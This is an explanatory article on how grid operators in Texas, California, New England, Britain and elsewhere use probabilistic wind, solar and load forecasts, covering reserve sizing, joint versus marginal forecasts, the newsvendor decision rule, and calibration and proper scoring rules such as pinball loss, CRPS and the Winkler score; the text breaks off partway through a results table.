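# Probabilistic forecasts of wind, solar and load in power systems, and the case for evaluating them jointly across sites

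## How power systems use forecasts of wind, solar and load

Probabilistic forecasts of wind, solar and load (electricity demand) give probabilities for how much electricity wind farms and solar plants will produce and how much customers will use, instead of a single number for each. System operators, the companies and public bodies that run electricity grids, rely on these forecasts, or on single-number ones, to decide which power stations to run and how much spare capacity to keep. They need forecasts for hundreds of plants and every hour of the coming week. An open question is whether it is enough to judge each forecast separately, or whether the whole set must also be right about which outcomes occur together.

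### Balance, net load and reserve

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators have to supply what customers use, second by second. Any mismatch changes the frequency of the alternating current, which falls when there is too little supply and rises when there is too much. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the grid in most of the state, calls on some capacity every four seconds to keep the frequency close to its 60 Hz target (Mago, 2023, *Usage of Probabilistic Wind and Solar Forecasts at ERCOT*).

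An operator can order a wind farm to produce less than the weather allows, but not more. Operators therefore plan around net load, which is the electricity demand left after subtracting wind and solar output. Other plants, storage and imports must supply it. In a typical example from the *Day Ahead Summer Report* (2026) of the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), forecast demand for the last hour of one June day was 23,729 MW and forecast net load was 18,326 MW. The difference of 5,403 MW is the expected wind and solar output, nearly all of it from wind because it was night.

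The same row puts demand plus operating reserve at 25,520 MW, which implies 1,791 MW of reserve. Reserve is capacity kept ready to cover a shortfall or surplus against the schedule, and operators buy it in products that differ in response speed. According to Mago, ERCOT has one product for the four-second corrections, one for the sudden loss of a generating unit, one that responds within ten minutes, and one that can start within thirty. The ten-minute and thirty-minute products exist in large part because of forecast errors. ERCOT sizes both from past errors in its net-load forecasts and adjusts them upward as wind and solar capacity grows.

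A load forecast for New England is partly a solar forecast, because rooftop solar sits on the customer's side of the meter and the operator sees it only as lower demand. *Probabilistic Applications in ISO-NE Operations* (Lutenegger, 2026) reports that the region has about 8,500 MW of rooftop solar, compared with a recent peak load of 26,024 MW. At midday on 20 April 2025, the region's load fell to 5,318 MW.

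### One operating day

Big power stations take hours to start, so operators begin planning the day before. *Value-Oriented Forecast Combinations for Unit Commitment* (2025) divides the task into two problems. In the first, called unit commitment, the operator uses a net-load forecast for each point on the network to decide which generators will be on in each hour and how much they should produce. In the second, close to delivery, the operator corrects the plan with newer information, but can use only the units chosen in the first, because a slow plant that wasn't started the day before can't start in time.

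In practice, operators use more than two steps. The table lists ERCOT's steps as *Nearest Neighbor Functional Curve Completion for Intraday Probabilistic Revisions* (Mago, Terrén-Serrano and Ludkovski, 2026) describes them.

| Step | When | Forecast behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead market | Closes at 10:00 the day before | Hourly demand, wind and solar, from weather models |
| Reliability commitment, which turns on extra plants if capacity looks short | Every hour | The latest hourly forecasts; those for wind and solar reach 168 hours ahead |
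| Dispatch, which sets each plant's output | Every 5 minutes | Short-term load, and wind and solar in 5-minute steps for the next 2 hours |
| Regulation | Every 4 seconds | None; it corrects the imbalance that remains |

Forecasts improve as delivery approaches. *Wind and Solar Forecasting Practices at ERCOT* (Mago, 2021) reports a mean absolute percentage error for wind of 4.28% a day ahead and 2.36% an hour ahead. The gain comes partly from newer weather forecasts and partly from observing the plants' current output. Terrén-Serrano and Ludkovski's update method uses the second source. It searches the records for days on which both the day-ahead forecast and the morning's output resembled today's, then treats the output on those afternoons as possible outcomes for this afternoon. In their example, a forecast made at noon for a simulated Texas wind farm was narrow for the early afternoon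 but almost flat for 8 p.m., with nearly every level of output about equally likely. By that hour, the morning's output was little help in predicting the farm's output.

At the five-minute scale, the age of the data starts to matter. At CAISO, an outside supplier's forecast for 14:05 to 14:10 used plant data from 13:45 to 13:50 (Motley, 2023, *Advances in the use of wind and solar forecasting*). CAISO's own "persistence" forecast, which carries the latest measured output forward, could use data from 13:56, and Motley credits it with a 50% improvement in accuracy over the suppliers' forecasts.

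Persistence forecasts, which assume that output stays constant, fail when the sun is going down. ERCOT's dispatch software held wind and solar output constant from one run to the next. In June 2021, ERCOT began raising the target for all other plants whenever the solar forecast showed a decline, so that they would start increasing their output early. Over the first three weeks, the mean error in the predicted solar change was 60 MW per five minutes, compared with 85 MW under the assumption of no change, according to Mago (2021).

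### Planning is a different exercise

Planners assess whether there will be enough generating capacity years from now. MISO, the operator for much of the central United States, shows a single timeline from resource planning 10 to 15 years ahead, through an annual check that members have enough capacity, to real-time operation. Weather forecasts are useful only for the last part of this timeline. NESO's *Energy Forecasting Strategy* (2025), a consultation draft from Great Britain's National Energy System Operator, puts the limit at about two weeks ahead. Beyond that, forecasts rely mostly on typical or pre-defined weather for the season, together with plant availability and changes in installed capacity and underlying demand.

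For still longer horizons, planners often use the weather of a past year. ERCOT's 2026 long-term load forecast uses 2022 as its base weather year, according to the committee briefing *SAWG presentation to WMS* (2026). Much of the difficulty lies in forecasting demand from data centres and cryptocurrency miners, which has little to do with weather. Planners also call a forecast with added assumptions, such as a policy decision, a "scenario". In daily operation, a scenario is one possible course of the coming hours or days, drawn from a forecast distribution.

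### From weather to power

Nearly every forecast beyond the next few hours starts with numerical weather prediction, a computer simulation of the atmosphere, though some newer weather models are trained AI systems instead. The output is a set of variables such as wind speed, sunlight and temperature at points on a grid. Forecasters then convert these values into megawatts of generation or load.

Forecasters use a power curve to convert wind speed to power output. A typical turbine produces nothing below about 3 metres per second. Its output then climbs steeply to its rated maximum at around 12 or 13 metres per second, stays there, and drops to zero at about 25, when the turbine shuts down to protect itself. The energy in moving air increases with the cube of its speed, so on the steep part of the curve, forecasting wind speed 10% too high can make the power forecast about 33% too high. On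 the flat part, the same error doesn't affect the power forecast. Near the shutdown speed, a small error can mean forecasting full output when the turbine will produce none, or the reverse.

A wind farm's output responds to wind differently from a single turbine's. Sørensen, Nystrup and colleagues write in *Recent developments in multivariate wind and solar power forecasting* that the farm's layout and the roughness of the surrounding land make the effect of wind direction hard, perhaps impossible, to express as a formula, so forecasters estimate it from data. They show separate curves for one Danish farm at 0, 12, 24 and 36 hours ahead because forecasters need the relation between *forecast* wind and power. They also warn that weather forecasts are often biased. Turbines may also be out of service. In February 2021, ice disabled wind farms across Texas, and ERCOT's vendors revised their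 icing forecasts as the farms reported outages.

A solar forecast starts from irradiance, the sunlight that reaches a surface. The sun's position is exactly predictable, which gives forecasters a firm starting point in "clear-sky" irradiance, the amount that would arrive without cloud. Clouds cause most of the error. A panel model then converts irradiance to power, allowing for the panels' tilt and temperature and the limits of the electronics. Snow or dust can make this conversion wrong even if the irradiance was right. Forecasters also correct raw weather-model output statistically, which Gneiting, Lerch and Schulz (2023) call post-processing in *Probabilistic solar forecasting*. Wind forecasters do much the same.

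Load models use temperature and the calendar (hour, weekday, season and holidays), so an error in the temperature forecast leads to an error in predicted heating or cooling demand. *Prototype Methodology for 7-Day Probabilistic Load Forecast* (Roberts, 2026) describes how New England's operator builds realistic weather scenarios from past forecast errors and runs them through its load model to see how much the load could vary. Human behaviour also causes errors. NESO lists tariffs, sporting fixtures and popular television as factors, and notes that forecasts and prices affect each other as more customers respond to price.

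Market instructions to reduce output are another, less obvious source of error. Forecasters fit their models to past output, which includes hours when plants were following these instructions. Anyone who fits a power curve to those hours will wrongly attribute the reduced output to weak wind. CAISO therefore collects a separate signal from some plants, which Motley describes as what the plant could produce if only weather and equipment limited its output.

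### The forms a forecast can take

An operator needs forecasts for two 100 MW wind farms, A and B, for a single hour tomorrow. The simplest is a point forecast, which gives one value for each farm, here 50 MW. An ensemble gives several possible values, often from repeated runs of a weather model with slightly different starting conditions. Suppose four runs give 20, 40, 60 and 80 MW for each farm.

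The other common forms can be derived from the ensemble. A quantile is the value that the outcome stays below with a stated probability. Gneiting and colleagues note that *m* ensemble members, sorted by size, can be read as quantiles at the levels 1/(*m*+1), 2/(*m*+1) and so on up to *m*/(*m*+1). Here, 20 MW is the 20% quantile and 80 MW is the 80% quantile. The range from lowest to highest is a prediction interval with a stated coverage of (*m*−1)/(*m*+1), or 60%. Texas vendors state quantiles as probabilities of exceedance (Khan 2025, *Probabilistic Near-term Uncertainty & Risk Assessments*). Their "POE80" is the output that the farm has an 80% chance of exceeding, which here is 20 MW. *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves* (2026) treats quantiles, exceedance probabilities and intervals as equivalent, which is true of a full set of them, but a single 60% interval does not determine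 the shape of the distribution.

Each of these is a marginal forecast, the predicted distribution of one quantity at one site and hour. None of them shows how much farm B produces when farm A produces 20 MW. The table gives two possible answers. Each row is a scenario with a probability of one in four.

| Scenario | Farm A (MW) | Farm B if the farms rise and fall together (MW) | Total (MW) | Farm B if one rises as the other falls (MW) | Total (MW) |
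|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 100 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 60 | 100 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 40 | 100 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 160 | 20 | 100 |

The marginal forecasts are identical in both cases, but an operator counting on 100 MW from the two farms falls short half the time in the first case and never in the second. A joint forecast is a single distribution over the outputs of both farms, including how those outputs depend on each other (statisticians call this dependence a copula). An aggregate forecast is the distribution of their total output alone.

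Point forecasts of the mean can be added, so the total is 50 plus 50, or 100 MW, in both cases. Adding quantiles can give the wrong total. The two 20% quantiles sum to 40 MW, which is the correct 20% quantile for the total in the first case but 60 MW too low in the second. CAISO had a similar problem when it added up separate uncertainties. Motley reported that this led to too much extra capacity at the peak and poor coverage at other hours. CAISO's newer requirements start from the uncertainty in net load itself.

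If the only decision is how much reserve to hold for the whole system, a good aggregate forecast may be all the operator needs. But the flow on a line between the two farms depends roughly on the difference in their output, which is zero in every scenario of the first case and as much as 60 MW in the second. The total doesn't determine this difference, since 100 MW could be 50 and 50 or 80 and 20. RTE, the French transmission operator, has to check that the current on every line stays below its limit, and Ducourau and Feliachi (2026), in *Diffusion Models for Multivariate Probabilistic Net Load Forecasting*, want joint forecasts for that purpose.

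The same point applies to hours as to sites. If "farm A" and "farm B" in the table were "five o'clock" and "six o'clock", the two cases would be a steady evening and one with a large swing. A full scenario has a value for every site at every hour. NESO's draft strategy gives an example of four scenarios for national wind: the highest peak, the lowest peak, and the earliest and latest times at which a rise in output passes 5 GW. Each scenario would need matching forecasts for individual plants and for regional demand.

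### Who makes the forecasts

Weather services such as Britain's Met Office run the atmospheric models. Commercial vendors turn the results into power forecasts, and operators commonly forecast load themselves. Khan reports that ERCOT builds its own load models and buys forecasts from two vendors for wind and two for solar. At CAISO, two suppliers each forecast the output of every large wind and solar plant, and staff choose which supplier's forecast is active. Another company forecasts rooftop solar.

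Unlike the other operators, NESO long relied on in-house forecasts and a single supplier of weather data. In its draft strategy, it criticised this arrangement as a single source of error. It now uses more weather sources and planned a trial of at least one outside vendor. NESO published the final strategy in March 2026, and its *Forecasting Stakeholder Focus Group* (2026) lists probabilistic forecasts among the data due for publication over the following year.

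In Australia the plants can supply forecasts too. The Australian Energy Market Operator must forecast wind and solar from five minutes to two years ahead, according to AEMO's *Participant Forecasting FAQ* (2023), but a plant's owner may submit a forecast for the next dispatch interval, often through a specialist company. By March 2025, 39 of 82 wind units did so, and dispatch used these forecasts in 40% of intervals, by the count in WattClarity's *Adoption and use of dispatch self-forecasting for wind units, Q1 2025* (2025). (WattClarity's publisher is an investor in one of the forecasting companies.)

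Using several forecast suppliers can improve accuracy and provide a backup. Sørensen and colleagues cite a study in which a combination of wind forecasts from three global weather models was about 10% more accurate than a forecast from a single weather provider. *Collaborative forecasting platform* (2026) reports that a Belgian trial cut the error of day-ahead point forecasts by 6–8% by letting independent forecasters compete and then combining their forecasts. MISO switches vendors automatically when a feed goes missing or performs badly, which has at times avoided as much as 350 MW of wind forecast error, according to Campbell (2026) in *Operationalizing Uncertainty*.

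ERCOT can use different forecast models for neighbouring regions in the same hour, and its hourly reports record which model it is using for each region, as ERCOT's *Notice of issue with reports containing hourly solar forecast* (2025) explains. Even if two vendors each give a sound distribution for their own region, the operator still has to work out the joint distribution. ERCOT does this for the system total with a tool that Khan describes. The tool takes the separate load, wind and solar forecasts, draws week-long sequences of past errors for all three from days that resemble the present one, and combines them into a distribution of net load for each of the next 168 hours.

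## Why operators need a distribution and not a single number

Anyone who uses a forecast has to choose a quantity, such as the energy to sell a day ahead or the number of power stations to start overnight. The best choice depends on the costs of choosing too much and too little, which are rarely equal in power systems. When they differ, the mean is usually the wrong quantity to plan for, and finding the right one requires knowing the rest of the distribution.

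### The cheapest commitment for one wind farm

Farm A in the earlier example had four equally likely outputs for one hour tomorrow: 20, 40, 60 and 80 MWh. Suppose its owner must commit today to deliver a set amount in that hour. Each MWh of shortfall costs £80, because the owner must buy replacement energy at a high price. Each MWh of surplus costs £20, because it sells for less than it would have fetched in advance.

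| Commitment (MWh) | Expected cost of shortfall | Expected cost of surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | £0 | £600 | £600 |
| 40 | £400 | £300 | £700 |
| 50 (the mean) | £800 | £200 | £1,000 |
| 60 | £1,200 | £100 | £1,300 |

No commitment is cheaper than 20 MWh. To see why, write *X* for the output, *q* for the commitment and *F*(*q*) for the probability that the output is *q* or less. The expected cost is

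*C*(*q*) = 80 · E[max(*q* − *X*, 0)] + 20 · E[max(*X* − *q*, 0)].

Raising *q* a little adds £80 per MWh if the output falls short, which has probability *F*(*q*), and saves £20 per MWh otherwise. The slope of the cost is therefore 80*F*(*q*) − 20(1 − *F*(*q*)), or 100*F*(*q*) − 20. The cost falls while *F*(*q*) is below 0.2 and rises once it is above, so the cheapest commitment is the 20% quantile. (With only four possible outputs, *F* jumps from 0 to 0.25 at 20 MWh, which puts the minimum there.)

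For any other pair of costs, the right quantile level is the surplus cost divided by the sum of the two costs. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. If the two costs are equal, the median is the right choice. The mean is the right choice in general only if the cost grows with the square of the error.

A system operator must decide how much generation other than wind and solar to have running while net load is still uncertain, and running short is much worse than burning some unnecessary fuel. If a MWh of shortfall costs 19 times as much as a MWh of surplus, the operator should have enough generation running to cover the 95% quantile of net load.

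Now compare two days with the same point forecast of 50 MWh. On the first, the weather is settled and the possible outputs are 45, 48, 52 and 55 MWh. On the second, a weather front will cross the region, but nobody knows quite when. If it arrives early the farm produces 90 or 95 MWh in the hour, and if it arrives late, 5 or 10. An output near 50 isn't even among the possibilities. With the same costs as before, three rules give these results:

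| Rule | Settled day | Day with a front | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit the mean, 50 MWh | £175 | £2,125 | £1,150 |
| Commit 10 MWh on both days | £800 | £925 | £862.50 |
| Commit each day's own 20% quantile (45, then 5 MWh) | £100 | £900 | £500 |

The middle row makes the comparison fair, because an owner with a single-number forecast can still use records of past errors to subtract a fixed margin instead of committing the mean. If the two kinds of day are equally common, the best fixed commitment is 10 MWh, which captures a bit under half of the possible saving. The rest comes from knowing which kind of day it is. If every day were equally uncertain, a point forecast and a good record of past errors would do just as well as a probabilistic forecast.

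### Britain on 8 January 2025

The costs of £80 and £20 are invented, and real costs change from hour to hour. On Wednesday 8 January 2025, Britain was cold and clear, with little wind. Ofgem (2025), the energy regulator, reports that wind output was about 2 GW lower than forecast, after a week in which the outlook kept worsening. Technical faults had also disabled 2.9 GW of cable capacity to continental Europe.

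At 20:30 the evening before, NESO had warned the market that its margin for the evening peak was 1,700 MW too small. The timeline in NESO's *Operational Transparency Forum* (2025) includes cuts of 800 MW and 200 MW to the wind forecast, a 300 MW increase in the demand forecast and the temporary loss of a 340 MW gas plant.

Companies that deliver less electricity than they have sold must pay an imbalance price for the shortfall. Current±'s *NESO Electricity Margin Notice issued amidst limited options* reports day-ahead prices of £300–400/MWh and an imbalance price that jumped to £2,900/MWh for delivery from 3 p.m. A wind farm that had sold a MWh for £350 and couldn't deliver it therefore lost £2,550.

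The system operator, NESO, reported a balancing bill of £21.6 million for the day in its *RIIO2 Business Plan 2 (2023-25) January 2025 Incentives Report* (2025). The day was the most expensive of the month, and operating reserve was the largest item. Somers (2026), in *The Cost of Coverage*, gives the commonly cited figure of £21 million and attributes the bill partly to the wind shortfall.

According to Ofgem, three gas-fired plants received just over £19 million. The two that received the most had told NESO before the day began that they would run in the morning and switch off at around 1 p.m. They could not have restarted in time for the evening peak, so NESO had to decide around midday, hours ahead, whether to keep them running. It paid them between £2,900 and £5,750/MWh to stay on. Wind was one cause of the bill, along with the cold, the broken cables and the bargaining position of a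 few inflexible plants.

NESO's spare capacity was lowest at 4:30 p.m., when it had 3.7 GW. The largest single source it had to be ready to lose was a cable carrying 1,424 MW. If a shortage is very expensive, the right decision leaves capacity unused on most days, so one evening's surplus is weak evidence that NESO bought too much.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to cost, because even a large error costs little when there is plenty of spare plant. In January 2025, NESO's day-ahead wind forecasts had a mean error of 4.54% of capacity against a benchmark of 5.44%, so NESO rated its performance as exceeding expectations. That same month included the day when balancing cost £21.6 million. The largest daily wind error, 8.97%, came on 6 January, when balancing cost no more than £10 million.

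The episode is good evidence that the two kinds of error have very different costs, but it doesn't prove that a probabilistic forecast would have reduced costs on 8 January. NESO's staff had already marked the day as a risk since 2 January.

### How much a distribution is worth

In theory, a decision based on the correct distribution can't have a higher expected cost than one based on its mean alone. The size of the gain has to be measured, and it is less well established than the theoretical result.

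NESO estimates that using probabilistic forecasts to set its reserve for each half-hour would save £2.5 million a month. That is £30 million a year, or about 1% of the £2.7 billion that Ofgem says NESO spent on balancing in 2024–25. NESO made this estimate while it was still putting the method into service, so it is not yet a measured saving.

Researchers have mostly studied trading, often with a battery that buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. The uncertain quantity is then the price rather than the wind. In *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices*, Hirsch and Ziel (2026) list ten studies that use quantile-based trading rules to estimate the value of probabilistic price forecasts, and argue that the most popular of these rules is a poor test.

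Under this rule, the trader uses the median forecast to pick the cheapest and most expensive hours of the next day. The trader then offers to buy in the cheap hour at any price up to, say, the 90% quantile, and to sell in the expensive hour at any price down to the 10% quantile. In Hirsch and Ziel's simplified version, either both trades go through or neither does. If the forecast is correct and the two prices are independent, both go through with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

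Now suppose a forecaster exaggerates the uncertainty, so that each order really has a 95% chance of success. Both orders then go through about 90% of the time. The average profit per completed trade falls, but the extra trades can more than make up for it, so that the exaggerated forecast earns more than the true one. A study that ranks forecasts by this profit can therefore rank the worse forecast higher. The rule also ignores how prices in different hours move together.

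Hirsch and Ziel then consider a battery scheduled by optimising over the full joint distribution of prices. Exaggeration is no longer the problem, but profit still only weakly separates good forecasts from bad ones. Two quite different forecasts earn the same profit if they pick the same hours to charge and discharge. From their theory and a case study of the German market, they conclude that ranking forecasting models by battery profits is unreliable. This weakens a good part of the published evidence on economic value, because a small difference in profit doesn't show that two forecasts are equally good, and a large one may come from the trading rule.

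### Objections from the control room

Many operators use scheduling programs that search for the cheapest plan given a single set of forecasts and can't take a distribution as input.

For a single decision, the newsvendor result easily reduces the distribution to one quantile, which existing software can take as readily as a mean. Quantiles work less well for a whole schedule, because the values for separate farms and hours can't simply be added up. The alternative is to run the schedule against many scenarios. New England's operator has an engine that produces 1,000 scenarios for each hour, with load, wind and solar consistent with each other. But according to Lutenegger, the tool that would check whether the system can operate under each one is a future capability.

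Operators also have to justify their decisions, often to people who know how the day turned out. After 8 January, a member of the public asked NESO why it had paid so much for gas power and so much less to customers willing to cut their use. NESO's reply, *Request for Information* (2025), gives maximum prices of £5,750/MWh for gas and £1,290/MWh for the customers' reductions, and explains that NESO buys the two on different timescales. NESO also published a unit-by-unit account of the capacity left unused that evening. A decision based on a single forecast number is easier to defend than one based on a probability, because one day's outcome can't confirm or refute a probability.

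With a probabilistic forecast, unlike a point forecast, an operator can agree in advance on the risk it will accept, then check over a year whether shortfalls occurred about as often as planned. NESO describes its new reserve method as buying reserve to match its appetite for risk in each period. A fixed margin also implies some level of risk, but that level is unstated and can vary from day to day.

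The more serious worry is that the distribution may be wrong. If an overconfident forecast put farm A's 20% quantile at 40 MWh instead of 20, the expected cost would rise from £600 to £700, still well below the £1,000 expected cost of committing the mean. If it put the quantile at 60 MWh, the expected cost would be £1,300, and the owner would have done better to ignore the distribution and commit the mean.

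Somers tested six forecasting methods at two British wind farms of 12.3 and 28.7 MW. Each method produced bands meant to contain the output 90% of the time, but some of the original day-ahead bands were too narrow. Adjusting the bands according to their recent misses, a technique called conformal prediction, brought every method close to 90% overall. Several methods still covered less than 90% in high winds and more than 90% in light winds. Coverage was worst when the wind was high but the weather model had forecast average wind. This happened in 16% of high-wind periods, and the bands then contained the output only about 55% of the time.

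Adjusting the bands separately for low, medium and high forecast wind cut the energy that fell outside them in high winds by over 40%, but it didn't help when the weather forecast had put the hour in the wrong category. Most of the high-wind misses were surpluses, which cost less than shortfalls in the farm A example, though Somers notes that surplus energy can incur a charge when the whole system has too much. An operator can guard against much of this by checking the bands in the conditions that matter most. A point forecast would have missed the same winds and given the operator less to check.

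### How far operators have adopted them

Hodge, Bessa and colleagues reviewed the field in *Towards Improved Understanding of the Applicability of Uncertainty Forecasts in the Electric Power Industry* and wrote that deterministic forecasts, which give a single number, were "still predominant in utility practice". Several years later, Larson (2024) still put deterministic forecasts from a single model under "now" and probabilistic forecasts under "future" in *Operational Forecasting Trends and Challenges*, a talk from the US research institute EPRI.

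The largest international group on the subject is Task 51 of the International Energy Agency's wind programme, with around 350 participants. In *Task 51*, from the group's annual report for 2025, Draxl, Giebel and Möhrlen call the gap between academic knowledge and industry practice "still large". They cite a study of 120 practitioners from more than 50 organisations, many of whom saw a need for better forecasting tools but had not put them into operation. In earlier results from the group's survey work, Tilg, Schicker and colleagues (2025) found gaps in awareness of uncertainty and in knowledge of the tools for handling it. That work concentrated on Alpine regions, so it is weak evidence about how many operators worldwide use probabilistic forecasts.

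Corinna Möhrlen, one of the task's managers, sees the obstacles as more organisational than mathematical. Möhrlen told Jørgensen (2025) that new tools need different parts of a business to work together, which is difficult. The group has designed two games in which forecast users practise making decisions with probabilities, partly to find out where they get stuck.

Operators have begun to adopt probabilistic forecasts. Lutenegger describes New England's operator as having more than 20 years of experience with deterministic forecasts, which it will keep, and about one year with probabilistic ones. It already has load distributions and wind and solar scenarios, and is using them to build a seven-day forecast of its capacity margin. Later it hopes to use the same scenarios to decide when plants may close for maintenance and how much reserve to hold in real time. NESO called its forecasting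 "predominantly deterministic" in late 2025, while the new reserve method was going into service. The Dutch grid is close to its limits, and *Incorporating Weather Uncertainty in Energy Forecasts* (Reeze, van Es and Schilders, 2026) explores using weather ensembles to anticipate overloads at the network company Alliander.

The Energy Systems Integration Group, whose workshops bring many of these operators together, has a user group for probabilistic forecasting and describes existing applications as "relatively early use cases". Its June 2026 programme included talks on daily risk assessment and on how much plant can be out for maintenance at once. Staff can consult a distribution for both uses without first replacing the software that schedules the power stations.

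## How a probabilistic forecast is judged at one site

An operator who plans with a forecaster's probabilities needs to know whether those probabilities are right. One day's outcome isn't enough to tell, so the evaluation requires a long series of forecasts, each paired with its outcome.

### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Output should fall below the 20% quantile in about 20% of hours, below the median in about half, and likewise for every other quantile. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, calls a forecast calibrated if nobody could tell the observation from a random draw from the forecast distribution. Sharpness is how narrow the distribution is. It depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can measure it before the outcomes are known.

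Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) argued in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that the aim is the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated. Either property is easy to achieve alone. For example, a forecaster who gives a single number every hour is as sharp as possible but almost always wrong.

A record of past output is enough to make a forecast that is calibrated but not sharp. In the earlier example of settled days and days with a weather front, a forecaster who never looks at the weather can list all eight possible outputs every day, each with a probability of one in eight. In the long run this forecast is perfectly calibrated. But its 20% quantile is 10 MWh every day, so an owner who follows it does no better than with the best fixed commitment and gets none of the saving that comes from telling the two kinds of day apart.

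Meteorologists call the long-run distribution a climatological forecast. Gneiting and colleagues compared one with an ideal forecast in a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round, the computer drew a number μ representing the current state of the atmosphere, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knew μ. The climatological forecaster knew only how outcomes vary over all rounds, so it issued the same distribution every time, with mean 0 and variance 2. Both were calibrated, since their 90% intervals contained 90.0% and 90.7% of the outcomes, but the ideal forecaster's intervals were narrower, with an average width of 3.29 compared with 4.65. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) attributes this kind of gap purely to the information each forecaster uses. An ideal forecast gets sharper with more weather stations and less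 sharp with noisier measurements.

### Coverage and the PIT histogram

The simplest check of calibration is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a prediction interval. A 90% interval should contain about 90% of outcomes. But coverage is easy to game. A forecaster could achieve exactly 90% coverage at farm A by giving an interval of 0 to 100 MW on nine days out of ten and, on the tenth, an interval so narrow and badly placed that it is sure to miss the outcome.

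The probability integral transform (PIT) checks all levels at once. For each hour, it is the probability *p* = *F*(*y*) that the forecast gave to an output no higher than the actual output *y*, where *F* is the forecast's cumulative distribution. If the forecast is calibrated, *p* is below 0.1 in a tenth of hours, between 0.1 and 0.2 in another tenth, and so on, so a histogram of *p* over many hours should be flat.

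When it isn't flat, its shape hints at the fault. A U shape usually means that the distributions are too narrow, because too many outcomes land at the extremes. A hump in the middle means that they are too wide. A slope means bias: if the forecasts are too high, outcomes tend to land low in the distribution and the bars are tallest on the left. For an ensemble, the checker counts where the outcome ranks among the members. With four members there are five possible positions, and each should occur a fifth of the time. (Several sites at once have no single order from lowest to highest, so joint forecasts need special multivariate rank histograms.)

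A flat histogram does not prove that a forecast is good. The climatological forecast has one, for instance. Gneiting and colleagues give another example, from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a master forecaster assigns each day's forecast to one of three students at random. One student always forecasts too high, one always too low, and the third always gives too wide a distribution. Every forecast is wrong, but the errors cancel almost completely, so the histogram is nearly flat.

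### Proper scoring rules

To rank forecasts, it helps to have one number that covers both calibration and sharpness. A scoring rule is a formula *S*(*P*, *y*) that gives a penalty to a forecast distribution *P* when the outcome is *y*. The rule is proper if honesty minimises the expected penalty. In the definition that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, use, this means that whenever the outcome *Y* really has distribution *Q*,

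E[*S*(*Q*, *Y*)] ≤ E[*S*(*P*, *Y*)] for every forecast *P*.

The rule is strictly proper if only *Q* itself reaches the minimum.

A penalty can reward both accuracy and sharpness and still fail this test. One example is the squared error of the forecast's mean plus the forecast's variance. The stated variance does not affect the squared error, so a forecaster always lowers the penalty by claiming a variance of zero, which hides all uncertainty. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) points out this flaw in the rule, which statisticians had used to choose between models.

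**Pinball loss** scores a single quantile. If *q* is the forecast of the quantile at level τ, the penalty is

τ(*y* − *q*) if *y* ≥ *q*, and (1 − τ)(*q* − *y*) if *y* < *q*.

At the 20% level, the pinball loss is 0.2 for each MWh of output above the forecast and 0.8 for each MWh below it. Multiplying these penalties by £100 gives the costs to farm A's owner, which are £20 per MWh of surplus and £80 per MWh of shortfall. The earlier argument that the owner should commit the 20% quantile therefore also proves that the pinball loss is proper, meaning that the expected penalty is lowest at the true quantile.

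**CRPS**, the continuous ranked probability score, applies to the whole distribution. It has two equivalent formulas:

CRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*x* ≥ *y*})² d*x* = E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′|.

In the integral, 1{*x* ≥ *y*} is 1 when *x* is at or above the outcome *y* and 0 otherwise. In the other formula, *X* and *X*′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the outcome, and the second rewards spread. Without the second term, a forecaster would expect to score best by putting all the probability on the median.

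Suppose an ensemble for farm A has two equally likely members, 40 and 60 MW, and the farm produces 50 MW. Each member is 10 MW from the outcome, so the first term is 10 MW. Two independent draws are the same half the time and 20 MW apart half the time, so they differ by 10 MW on average, and the second term is half of that, 5 MW. The CRPS is 10 − 5 = 5 MW. The integral gives the same answer. Between 40 and 60 MW, *F* is 0.5, and the outcome's distribution is 0 below 50 MW and 1 above it. They differ by 0.5 across that 20 MW range, so the integral is 0.5² × 20 = 5 MW.

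For a point forecast, the CRPS is the absolute error. A point forecast of 50 MW would have scored a perfect 0 in that hour. But if the true distribution is 40 or 60 MW with equal chances, the point forecast always scores 10 and the ensemble always scores 5. The CRPS also equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels, so it suits a forecast with many users whose costs differ. The energy and variogram scores are also proper penalties, but for joint forecasts.

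**The Winkler score**, also called the interval score, is for prediction intervals. For an interval from *l* to *u* with a stated coverage of 1 − α, it is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (the distance by which *y* falls outside the interval).

Farm A's 60% interval ran from 20 to 80 MW, so α is 0.4 and each MW outside the interval adds 2/α = 5 to the score. An outcome of 50 MW scores 60, the width of the interval, and an outcome of 85 MW scores 60 + 5 × 5 = 85. The factor 2/α makes the score proper. Raising the upper edge by 1 MW always adds 1 to the score, and subtracts 2/α when the outcome lies above the edge. These changes cancel on average when the probability of an outcome above the edge is α/2, as it should be for a central interval.

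Gneiting and Raftery tested three kinds of 95% interval on a simulated series whose uncertainty changed from step to step. The interval from the true distribution had a coverage of 95.01% and an average width of 4.00. Another interval, designed to be as narrow as possible on average while keeping the right coverage, had a coverage of 94.98% and an average width of 3.79. It was narrower because it shrank to a single point when uncertainty was highest, which is when a user needs an interval. Its Winkler score was worse, at 5.2 compared with 4.8 for the true interval (lower is better). Choosing the sharpest calibrated forecast is therefore safe only if calibration means more than average coverage.

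Real wind data show a similar conflict. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind farm, on the border of Oregon and Washington. The comparison used 5,136 forecasts between May and November 2003. The persistence method started from the latest speed and added recent errors. The autoregressive method was a standard time-series model. The regime-switching method also used measurements from two other towers and fitted a separate model to each weather pattern.

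| Method | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width (m/s) | CRPS (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 89.2% | 7.51 | 1.20 |
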